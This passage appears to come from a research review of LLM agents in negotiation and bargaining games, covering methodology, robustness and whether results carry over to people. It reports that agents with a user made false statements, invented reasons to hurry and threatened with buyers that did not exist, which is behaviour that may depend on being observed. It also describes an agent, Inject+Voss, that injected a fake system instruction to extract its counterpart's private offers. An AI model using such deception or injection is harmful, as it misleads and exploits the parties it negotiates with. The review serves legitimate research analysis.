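Outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

Across all negotiations, including those without a deal, agents with warmer prompts earned more. They also reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents claimed more value in negotiations over price but reached fewer deals.

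Among completed deals alone, the pattern partly reversed, with warm agents earning less than cold ones in negotiations over several issues. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents do well by avoiding failed negotiations rather than by getting better terms. Their overall results support the point about failed negotiations, but the point about terms is harder to establish because warm and cold agents close deals with different counterparts. In this invented example, each agent meets one easy counterpart and one difficult one.

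| Agent | Points from the easy counterpart | Points from the difficult counterpart | Average per completed deal | Average over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 60 | No deal | 60 | 30 |
| Warm | 60 | 30 | 45 | 45 |

The warm agent does just as well with the easy counterpart and better with the difficult one, yet it has the lower average per completed deal. Looking only at completed deals undoes the matching, because the agents influence which negotiations end in a deal. The completed-deal columns in Bergemann and colleagues' results have the same problem, so the columns that count failures as zero give a fairer comparison.

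The competition also cannot show that making a prompt warmer would improve it, because people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, whose prompt told it to build rapport above all else, then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. Its success could have come from the rapport, the careful listening or the instruction to exploit what it learned. A matched test would take many existing prompts, add a sentence asking for warmth to a random half of them, and compare the results.

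The large number of negotiations does not help with this, because warmth is a property of each agent's prompt and there were only 451 agents. Satisfaction is also a weaker measure than money or points, since the counterparts were language models rating their own experience. In a validation study, such ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Because anyone could submit any strategy, the competition also uncovered tactics the organisers had not planned to test. An agent called Inject+Voss sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that the answers would stay hidden. Inject+Voss then held out for terms at least as good as those the other agent had revealed. It was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. The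 overall winner, NegoMate, was prompted to work through its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation. These cases show that such strategies can succeed against this pool of agents, but not how much each part of a prompt contributed.

### Predicting an unfamiliar agent

A large dataset can also help an agent predict what a new opponent will do. Shapira and colleagues used GLEE's 13 models as the training population for a prediction method, then tested it on 91 agents from a student competition held in December 2025. The GLEE agents differed only in their model, while the students' agents all used versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash but had different scaffolds. The test therefore measured whether patterns learned from differences between models help predict the behavior of agents with different scaffolds.

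The method turns each decision into a row of a table. Some columns describe the rules, the current offer and earlier offers, and others summarise the conversation in numbers. More columns come from a small language model, with one to two billion parameters, which is given the game so far and the same decision. The researchers ignore its answer and use numbers from its internal layers, which can contain information missing from the answer.

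A program called TabPFN then predicts the missing entry, such as whether the agent will accept an offer. It needs no retraining for each new agent, because it takes completed rows as examples. The examples are up to 3,000 decisions from GLEE, plus all the decisions from a few of the agent's own earlier games. A marker identifies the agent's own rows.

Shapira and colleagues scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen accepted offer than to a randomly chosen refused one. Guessing scores 0.5. In bargaining, the AUC was 0.67 without any earlier games from the agent, 0.75 with four and 0.83 with 16. In negotiation, it rose only from 0.81 to 0.85, perhaps because the prices and values already made most decisions easy to predict.

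| Method, with 16 earlier games | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Without the small model's internal data | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for the prediction | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The full method also predicted the students' next offers in bargaining. For a $10,000 split, its typical error was $473, compared with $552 without the small model's internal data. In negotiation, the internal data did not clearly improve its predictions of offers.

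These comparisons are also matched, because each method predicted decisions by the same agents. Adding the internal data improved the predictions, but this does not show what caused the agents' decisions.

A feature can help predict an outcome without affecting it. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal. Conversation length could therefore help predict failure, but cutting a conversation short would not necessarily produce a deal, since a hard bargainer may cause both the length and the failure. Similarly, if removing a column from the table makes predictions worse, the column is informative, but changing what it measures might not change the agent's decision.

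The problem may be less severe for the size of an offer in these games than in a company's log. An opponent usually knows little about the agent beyond what appears in the rules and the conversation, and the predictor is given both, though the conversation is compressed into a summary. The predictor can also learn little about offers that nobody made.

A predictor with a high AUC can still lead a proposer to make the wrong offer, because AUC measures only how well the predictor ranks decisions. In the $100 ultimatum game from the first section, the best offer was $40. Responders accepted 90% of $40 offers and 98% of $50 offers. Suppose a predictor's estimates were the cubes of these probabilities, or 73% and 94%, and likewise for every other offer. Its AUC would be the same as if it gave the true probabilities, because the ranking would be the same. But a proposer who trusted the estimates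 would expect to earn $44 by offering $40 and $47 by offering $50, and so would wrongly choose $50 over $40. An experimenter could find out how the students' agents respond to different offers by sending them offers chosen at random, and then compare the acceptance rates with the predictions.

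## Which changes to a simulation overturn its results?

### A different mix of games

Suppose model X earns 4 percentage points more than model Y in short negotiations and 2 points less in long ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, X leads by 1 point. But if 90% of a company's negotiations are long, and both models play as they did in the benchmark, Y leads by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 points, so the company should choose Y.

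The general formula is

Lead = Σ wₖ × dₖ

where dₖ is X's lead in games of type k and wₖ is the share of games of that type. In the example, the lead is zero when two-thirds of the games are long. That threshold is more useful to a company than the 1-point lead, since the company may not know its exact mix of deals but can probably tell which side of two-thirds it is on.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because most of the weight falls on some of the games. If each model played 200 short and 200 long games and payoffs had a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two models would be ±1.8 points with equal weights and ±2.3 points with 90% of the weight on long games. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of negotiation that the benchmark left out.

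The choice of models affects an average in the same way. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play repeated two-option games. In half of the games, the players exchanged a short, non-binding message before each round. Messages reduced how often players switched options between rounds by 44.9 percentage points on average. The reduction was 83.2 points for Qwen 2.5, 73.5 for Granite 3.3, 14.5 for Gemma 2 and 8.3 for Falcon 3. With only Gemma and Falcon, the average would have been 11.4 points.

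### Wording, labels and order

Small changes to a prompt's wording can change how models rank. *MEMO* (2026) used five prompts for Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game. All five gave the same rules, but one cast the player as a gladiator, for example, and another as a spy. The opponents stayed the same, yet changing the prompt reversed some results between pairs of models and reshuffled the ranking. The prompt's language can also affect how models play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models were most likely to betray the other player unconditionally when prompted in Arabic, although the rules and payoffs were the same in every language.

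Writing two prompts that differ only in style is hard. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared three descriptions of one bluffing game, and changing the wording had the largest effect of any of its robustness checks. But only the original description used the word "bluff" and gave an example of bluffing, so the effect may reflect different instructions as well as a different style. The sample was also small, with ten games for each model and wording.

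Even the letters that name the options can affect choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B often chose the better option with over 90% probability when it was labeled A, but with much lower probability when it was labeled B. The model still favored A when the prompt listed B first, so it was responding to the letter, not the position. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, mostly lost the bias.

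Swapping the labels shows how much they affect the result. Suppose a model cooperates in 70% of games when A means "cooperate" and in 40% when B does. An experimenter who used only the first labelling would report 70%, but the average of the two, 55%, is the better estimate of how cooperative the model is. The labelling shifts the result by 15 points either side of that average.

Lorè and colleagues did not make this check in their main experiment. The options were always labelled A and B, A always came first, and the payoffs appeared in a fixed order. They describe the effect of these choices as an unresolved question. It matters because, without messages, 91.5% of players using Qwen and 83.2% of those using Granite switched options after every round. Independent random choices can't explain this, because a player who picks A with probability p each time switches with probability 2p(1 −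 p), which is never more than 50%. A preference for one letter can't explain it either, since that would lead to repetition. A tendency to avoid writing the same letter twice in a row would fit this pattern, and messages might then reduce switching partly by interrupting that tendency.

One of their follow-up tests gives this explanation some support. They inserted irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", before Qwen's choice in rounds that had already been played. This reduced Qwen's expected switching by 7.4 points, while a real message reduced it by 12.9. But when the same sentences appeared as a message from the other player, expected switching rose by 8.2 points, so interruption alone can't explain the effect.

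Randomising labels and order in every game takes almost no work. Affonso (2026), for instance, randomised the option labels in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Varying the wording takes more work, because a claim about a game, not just about one prompt, requires a sample of prompts. If the gap between two models typically varies by 5 points from one wording to another, a study with a single wording has a margin of error of about ±10 points, however many games it runs. Ten wordings would reduce this to about ±3. GLEE used one prompt for each kind of game, so its published margins don't include this uncertainty.

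### Familiar games

The prisoner's dilemma and other famous games appear in many textbooks, so a model may remember the answer instead of working it out. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 standard games and found that their scores for coordination and strategic reasoning were fairly similar, which Affonso attributes to the formal and logical material in their training text. The models may have learned to reason from that material, or they may remember the same solutions.

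An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing a rule so that the remembered answer is wrong. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and each bidder should bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose the winner instead pays the average of the two highest bids. A bidder values the item at $80 and has one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

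| Bid | When this bid would be best | Chance of winning | Average payment if it wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | The winner pays the second-highest bid | 80% | $60 | $16 |
| $40 | The winner pays its own bid | 40% | $30 | $20 |
| $53 | The winner pays the average of the two | 53% | $40 | $21.33 |

A model that bids $80 here is probably repeating the textbook answer, while one that consistently bids about $53 has probably done the calculation.

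A simpler test is possible with data from Lorè and colleagues, who changed only the payoffs in the prompt and never named the games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, B earns a player more than A whatever the other player does, while in Harmony, A always earns more. This table shows how often each model chose A without messages.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7% | 50.1% |
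| Granite 3.3 8B | 48.3% | 53.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.8% | 93.1% |

Choosing A in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can be sensible because it may encourage the other player to cooperate, but choosing B in Harmony only loses money. Qwen and Granite chose B in Harmony about half the time, so they seem to have largely ignored the payoffs. If they had been remembering a textbook answer, they would have repeated one choice instead of alternating. Stronger models would probably respond more to the payoffs.

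Another check is to disguise the game. Sobotka and colleagues drew new payoffs at random for each game, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They then repeated some tests with the model cast as the head of a company choosing a business strategy. The larger models estimated what the other player would do about as well as before, but the smaller ones did substantially worse. The researchers suggest that the extra wording may have distracted the smaller models. They did not use the disguised version to test how well models acted on their estimates.

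### When nothing seems to be at stake

In most simulations, agents negotiate over money that nobody will pay, and they may behave differently if they recognise this. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a related change by giving the agent a user to answer to. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, mostly from 2026, in seven games. In one condition, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In the other, a second language model played the user. The agent could consult this user, who had to approve the final deal.

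Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. They also misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often, for example by making inaccurate statements or inventing reasons to hurry. One agent threatened to go to other buyers, though the game had no other buyers.

Pan and colleagues then made the user passive, with stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The extra earnings disappeared, but the increase in misconduct remained. When the user talked normally at the start and was passive afterwards, agents earned 7% more than with no user. The extra earnings therefore seem to have come from what users told their agents. A benchmark that recorded only payoffs would not detect the misconduct, because the two were uncorrelated.

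The effect on earnings also depended on the game. It was 35.8% when the agents haggled over one price but close to zero in two games where they divided several kinds of item. If those two games made up 90% of the mix of games, the average gain would be only about 2%.

A change like this can reverse a ranking if it affects some models more than others. Pan and colleagues found that having a user raised earnings by 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. If Haiku had earned 10% less than Sonnet without a user, it would earn about 5% more than Sonnet with one.

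This is only indirect evidence about test awareness, because the experiment varied whether a user was present, not what the agent believed about the stakes. A direct test would use three sets of prompts that differ only in whether they say the deal is simulated, say it will bind a real buyer, or say neither. The agent might not believe the statement, so the experimenter should also ask the agent, in a copy of the conversation, how likely the deal is to be real. Comparing transcripts that mention a test with those that do not would be less reliable because, for example, an odd offer from the other side might both raise the agent's suspicions and change its next move.

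### Newer models

GLEE's 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025. The GLEE Competition of August 2026 used the same games, but entrants built their own scaffolds, so it was not a rerun of the original prompts with newer models. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, entered agents that combined fixed rules with Claude Sonnet 5.

Equal splits were still attractive in bargaining games where players did not know each other's discount factors or which round would be the last. Srivastava and Aglan found that opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of exactly half the money, but only 61% of offers of 48%. The opponents included people as well as agents, so these acceptance rates are not for language models alone.

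Some of GLEE's findings about rules have parallels in newer models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a game in which two agents repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. The first attack ended the game. When the number of rounds was unknown, 65% of games ended in an attack. Allowing messages reduced this to 42.5%, and announcing that there would be exactly ten rounds raised it to 100%. These differences remained when Chupilkin left out any one of the four models, but the study did not test other wordings of the prompt. In GLEE's bargaining games, messages raised efficiency and a known last round lowered it, though by only a few percentage points.

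However, a known ending does not always stop models from cooperating. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. These results may differ from Chupilkin's partly because a single attack ended the game in Chupilkin's study, so one wary player was enough to prevent cooperation.

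How cooperative a model is can change sharply from one version to the next, as these cooperation rates from Affonso's study show.

| Developer | Older model | Middle model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so not all of the company's newer models show the decline. Affonso also warns that a business switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that betrays its partner 33 times as often. But the published rates imply that betrayal would rise from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. That increase is still large enough to make an old ranking a poor guide to new models in games that reward trust.

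A small rerun of GLEE could show how much its results change with newer models. The new models would play a sample of the original configurations with the original prompts, alongside at least one of the original 13 models. Llama 3.3 70B would be a practical choice because its weights are public, so no company can withdraw it. About 310 games per model would be enough to detect a 3-point difference in average payoff, given how much payoffs vary between GLEE's bargaining games. Testing whether the effect of a rule, such as allowing messages, had changed by 3 points would take about twice as many games per model under each version of the rule.

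### Wrong beliefs or poor moves

Two agents can make the same bad offer for different reasons. In the $100 ultimatum game from the first section, an offer of $20 earns the proposer $40 on average and an offer of $40 earns $54. One agent may offer $20 because it believes that 95% of responders will accept, when only half do. Another may know the true acceptance rates and still offer $20. Both lose $14 a game, but better information would help only the first. The loss can be divided as follows:

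Loss = (best possible payoff − payoff from acting on the agent's beliefs) + (payoff from acting on the agent's beliefs − actual payoff)

The first bracket is the cost of wrong beliefs, and the second is the cost of failing to act on them.

Sobotka and colleagues measured both in repeated games with two options. The opponent chose between its options at random with fixed odds, which the model had to infer from earlier rounds. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates these odds from the numbers inside the model's network, and calculated what the model would have earned by choosing the best reply to that estimate. For Llama 3.1 70B, failure to act on the estimate accounted for 96% of the loss.

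The probe finds information in the network that the model may not use when it chooses. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to suggest a different opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The loss from poor choices also appeared when the researchers used the models' stated estimates instead of the probe's.

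GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did better in the simplest games. In only 8.5% of games with two options would it have received a higher payoff by acting on its own stated estimates, compared with 28.1% of games with three. The model had to answer with a single letter, so an agent with room to reason in writing might do better.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar problem in negotiation. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025, negotiated ten terms of a car sale. In some conditions, one or both sides saw a ranked list of what the other wanted. Each side's outcome was scored on a scale where 0 is worth the same to that side as walking away and 1 is its ideal deal.

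| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer, while the seller's score fell by 0.044, which could be due to chance. These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed deals count as zero, the informed seller's score falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's stays at about 0.56, so the information helped neither side.

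The agents' written reasoning suggests that they knew what the other side wanted. Informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, though they could have copied some of this from the list in their prompt. But the agents did not use this knowledge well. A seller who gives up its preferred interior should ask for a higher price in return, but sellers who did so got almost the same price as those who did not make the concession. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

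Cosentino and colleagues also made agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not make the agreements more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 negotiations per condition the increase could be due to chance.

To separate the two causes, experimenters need to record what an agent believes before it moves. Asking the agent directly may affect its play, since Sobotka and colleagues found that adding a model's estimates to its prompt changed its choices substantially without reliably improving its payoff. It is safer to ask the agent in a separate copy of the conversation which offers the other side would accept. If the opponent is a program with known rules, experimenters can then calculate both parts of the loss for every offer.

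## Do results from games between models carry over to people?

A company that uses games between models to choose a negotiating agent hopes the agent will also do well against people. A researcher who replaces human participants with models hopes the models will choose as people do. Either hope could be justified without the other. An agent might beat people because it plays differently from them, and a model that perfectly imitated a typical customer could be a poor salesperson.

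### People against one model

GLEE also includes games with people. Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks. The other player was always Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they chose because it was cheap and played well. Participants saw an ordinary first name for it and no indication that it was a model. The table shows people's earnings relative to those of Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role, in percentage points, statistically adjusted for differences between games.

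| Game and role | People | Range of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, Alice | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Bargaining, Bob | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Negotiation, Alice (seller) | −26.6 | 0 to +4.0 |
| Negotiation, Bob (buyer) | −14.5 | 0 to +5.3 |
| Persuasion, Alice (seller) | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, Bob (buyer) | +54.8 | 0 to +28.3 |

In every role, people earned either more than all 13 models or less than all of them. But people played against only one model, so these figures cannot show which model bargains best with people. The students in Zhu and colleagues' business-school cases also faced only one, GPT-5. To test whether a ranking carries over, several models have to face people, as 19 did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion. A rerun of GLEE would need about 310 bargaining games per model. If payoffs varied as much with people as they do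 between models, the same number would be enough here, and ranking all 13 models would take about 4,000 players. GLEE recruited nearly that many for a total of $2,245.

Success in games between models may not carry over to games with people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded colored chips. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colors. People played only with people, and models only with copies of themselves. In games with three colors, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents 62%.

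Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o copies reached similar total gains in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and others often refused. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, and its copies usually accepted. A group's total gain doesn't measure how much an agent loses by overpaying. If a blue chip is worth $0.90 to the buyer and $0.20 to the seller, selling it creates a gain of $0.70. At a price of one green chip, worth $0.50 to both, the buyer gains $0.40 and the seller $0.30. At a price of two, the buyer loses $0.10 and the seller gains $0.80, but the total is still $0.70. An agent that overpays can therefore achieve a high total gain when trading with its copies but lose money when trading with people.

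### Does the first offer anchor people?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that people did badly as Bob in bargaining because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. The correlation between the first offer and the final payoff of the player who made it was 0.63 when Gemini made the offer to a person, and 0.18 when a person made it to Gemini.

Impatience could produce the same pattern. A person playing Bob who wants to finish quickly will accept many first offers. Each time, Alice's payoff is exactly what she asked for, so the correlation rises with the share of first offers that Bob accepts. Impatience matters less when the person plays Alice, because Gemini decides whether to accept.

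The players had little reason to hold out for a larger share. The average bonus was 15 cents, according to one instruction screen for a game in which players divided $10,000. If bonuses were proportional to payoffs and 15 cents corresponded to half the money, a player who fell 17 percentage points behind lost about 5 cents.

Some players were also not paying attention. Shapira and colleagues excluded 26.8% of those who started because they failed one of two checks. At the end of the bargaining game, 22.7% could not pick their game's inflation rate from four options. If everyone who didn't know the rate guessed at random, a quarter of them would have passed and would make up about a tenth of the players who remained.

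The existing data allow a partial test of whether low effort caused the high correlation. The average bonus rose from $3 an hour in games where the stated sum was $100 to $9 an hour in games where it was $1 million. If low effort was the cause, the correlation should be weaker in the million-dollar games, although the larger sum on the screen might also affect how people play.

The correlation also depends on what Alice asks for. For example, Bob might accept any demand up to 60% and otherwise get Alice to agree to an equal split, with no loss from delay. If Alice asks for 50%, 55% or 60% equally often, the correlation between her demand and her payoff is 1. If she asks for 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% equally often, it is −0.26, even though Bob follows the same rule. Since people and Gemini probably made different ranges of demands, comparing 0.63 with 0.18 does not isolate differences in how they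 responded to demands.

The mix of games could contribute as well. A patient Alice can reasonably ask for more and expect to earn more, so demands and payoffs can be correlated across configurations without any anchoring. People played only 78 of the 768 combinations of bargaining configuration and role, and the researchers chose many of these at random, so the games with a human Alice differed from those with a human Bob.

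Anchoring also does not explain much of the table. It cannot explain why people did well as Alice in bargaining, because the responder was then Gemini, which, according to Shapira and colleagues, is less prone to anchoring. In the negotiation game, the seller names the first price, yet people did worst as sellers. If the values in these games resembled those in GLEE's full set of configurations, the surplus averaged about 14% of the price scale. Even if Gemini had captured all of that surplus as the seller, a seller earning 26.6 points less would have lost money on average. Many people may therefore have sold the product for less than it was worth to them, which suggests that they misunderstood the game or rushed through it.

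An experiment could isolate anchoring by choosing Alice's first demand at random and asking every Bob what split he would propose before letting him accept. If Bobs who saw a demand of 80% proposed less for themselves than Bobs who saw 60%, the first number must have influenced them. Comparing only the counteroffers of people who refused would be misleading, because those who refuse a demand of 60% are tougher on average than those who refuse 80%.

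### Training a predictor on simulated customers

Whether models can stand in for people depends partly on what the researcher needs. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) needed training data for a program that predicts human choices. Their data came from a phone game in which a simple program plays a travel agent and a person plays the customer. The travel agent has seven real reviews of a hotel and shows the customer one of them, without its score. The customer earns a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, and then learns which it was. A game lasts ten rounds, and each customer meets six travel agents, each following a different rule, such as always showing the best review.

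The researchers had language models play the customer thousands of times, with instructions such as "behave like an optimistic person". They trained a small predictor on the simulated choices and tested how well it predicted the choices of 100 people.

| Source of the training data | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 4,096 customers simulated by Qwen-2 72B | 79.1% |
| 110 people | about 78% |
| Simulated customers who react only to the latest review | 76.6% |
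| 4,096 customers simulated by Chat-Bison | 76.0% |
| 4,096 customers simulated by Llama 3 8B | 71.9% |

Qwen-2's simulated customers produced a slightly better predictor than the 110 real ones did, but there were 37 times as many of them. None of the other four models beat the real customers, and three did worse than the crude simulation that used only the latest review, so a researcher without any human data would not have known which model to trust.

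Human data also helped when the researchers used the 110 people's choices to train Llama 3 8B further, then had it simulate new customers. Llama 3 8B had been the weakest simulator, but accuracy rose to 80.1%, higher than with Qwen-2. The predictor's stated probabilities were still off by an average of 15 percentage points. Adding the 110 people's choices to its training data cut this error to 8 points without changing its accuracy. The error matters to a seller who needs to know how many customers will buy, not just which choice is more likely.

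The simulations worked better when they captured how people respond to experience. The best training data came from models whose choices depended on the previous two rounds in much the same way as people's did, though a pattern across five models is weak evidence. There is stronger evidence in that the data became less useful when the researchers let the simulated customer see only the last one or two rounds. The researchers found something similar in GLEE's persuasion games. Given at least four rounds of history, predictors trained on 1,024 games between models did better than predictors trained on 72 games with human buyers.

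In that work, the predictor had already seen the travel agents' strategies during training. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) addresses the harder task of predicting how people respond to strategies missing from the training data, a form of off-policy evaluation. The study collected 87,204 decisions from 245 people. The researchers trained predictors on 210 people who had faced one set of six travel agents, then tested them on the other 35, who had faced a different six.

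Their simulated customers were much simpler than language models. In each round, the customer followed one of three rules: trust a travel agent whose recent reviews had been accurate, go if the review sounded good enough, or choose at random. As the game went on, the customer became more likely to ignore these rules and simply make the right choice, which represented learning. The probability of following rule i after T rounds was

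pᵢ(T) = pᵢ(0) × Π (1 − γₜ)

where γₜ is a random number between −η/10 and η, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1, for example, the chance of following any of the three rules falls to about 63% after ten rounds, and the customer makes the right choice the other 37% of the time.

Adding these simulated customers to the human training data raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6%. In the hard cases, where 15 versions of the predictor disagreed with each other, accuracy rose more, from 53.7% to 60.8%. Training on the simulated customers alone gave only 78.6%. When the researchers set η to zero, so that the customers never learned, the simulation no longer helped. Its value came largely from the correct assumption that people improve with practice.

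High accuracy does not guarantee a good estimate of a new strategy's sales. At 83.6% accuracy, the predictor gets about 16 of every 100 decisions wrong. If it wrongly predicts eight purchases and eight refusals, the errors cancel out and its sales total is right, but if it wrongly predicts 16 purchases, it overstates sales by 16.

### Base models and aligned models

The simulated customers in the 2024 study came from chat models. A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Its developers then align it by training it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether this extra training makes models better or worse at predicting people's behavior.

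The researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its aligned version, on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions. The decisions came from GLEE's three games and from ten-round versions of two simple games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to a person's decision and measured how likely it was to continue with "accept" rather than "reject", or the equivalent. The model in each pair whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won. They left out pairs in which neither model predicted people reasonably well.

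| Human decisions | Won by base model | Won by aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of repeated game | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Two-option games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

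In repeated games, base models matched human choices better than the models they were paired with in the large majority of comparisons, but the pattern reversed for games played once and for lotteries. It also seemed to reverse in the first round of the repeated games, although only the bargaining result is too lopsided to be chance. The prompt's format does not explain the base models' advantage, since they still won about five times as often when both models in a pair received the same format. The large number of Qwen models in the sample does not explain it either, because base models also won most comparisons in each of the next six largest model families. The advantage was larger in bargaining, where the base model's correlation with human choices was typically higher by 0.22 to 0.36, depending on the size of the model, than in the two simple repeated games, where the difference was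 at most about 0.11.

In bargaining and negotiation, later rounds include only people whose game did not end in an early deal, so the reversal could partly reflect who is still playing. But every persuasion game lasts 20 rounds, and the base models took the lead there too. That supports the researchers' view that the history between the players explains the reversal. People retaliate, bluff and stop trusting a seller who has misled them, and base models seem to predict this behavior better.

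The researchers conclude that alignment makes models better at describing what people should do than what they actually do. "Should" could refer to behavior that people approve of, such as cooperation and fairness, or to the textbook solution, which in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to betray the other player. The direct evidence concerns the textbook solution. In games played once, the correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for aligned models' predictions, 0.28 for base models' predictions and 0.62 for people's actual choices. This explains why aligned models predict people's choices well in these games, but it does not establish that a bias toward fairness causes their errors in longer games.

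All 120 pairs have public weights, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models. Other evidence suggests that the problem persists in newer models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports the same effect across model families and sizes, with a wider gap in newer generations even though base models keep getting more human-like. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, found that leading models could play repeated rock-paper-scissors with more strategic depth than people, so a model can become a worse substitute for human players as it gets better at a game.

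Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that substituting models for people generally fails in strategic settings, and that neither persona prompts nor further training on human choices has closed the gap. Teo's explanation is that people depart from the textbook answer because their ability to calculate is limited, while models can retrieve the answer from their training text. The hotel results are consistent with this, because a model can behave differently from people and still produce useful training data, as Qwen-2 did, and further training on human choices can narrow the gap without closing it.

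### Giving the model a theory of human error

Another approach is to tell the model how people's reasoning departs from the ideal. Cheng and colleagues, who prompted models to follow equations from psychology and economics, also tested this against real decisions. They used records of 56,623 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and an equation known as Grether's model:

Odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

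The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. An ideal reasoner has α and β both equal to 1. If the odds of guilt start at 1 to 4 and the evidence is eight times more likely under guilt, the odds become 2 to 1, a 67% chance of guilt. Someone who underweights evidence, with β at 0.5, reaches only 41% and might acquit.

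Cheng and colleagues estimated α and β from the verdicts in each court session and put them in the model's prompt. This raised the stronger models' rate of matching real verdicts by 4.7% to 9.1% compared with persona prompts. Part of the gain may have come from information in the estimates about how often that court convicted. Prompting did not work reliably with small models, so the researchers trained three of them to follow such equations. Training reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5% for settings outside the training range, but the target was the equation's answer rather than a person's.

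### What simulation predicts and what it misses

Simulation has worked best for predicting choices between two options. Simulated players have helped predict about four in five decisions in the hotel game, and aligned models predict choices in one-round games and lotteries fairly well. But the crude simulation that reacted only to the latest review came within 3 percentage points of the accuracy achieved with Qwen-2's simulated customers, which suggests that much of this accuracy requires little understanding of strategy.

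Simulation has done worse at predicting how much people earn. In GLEE, people's average payoff was outside the range of the 13 models in all six roles. The models also would not have predicted that, relative to Gemini, people do better as Alice than as Bob in bargaining but worse as Alice in negotiation. Better-paid and more attentive players might have come closer to the models, so the gap may not be entirely due to flaws in the simulation.

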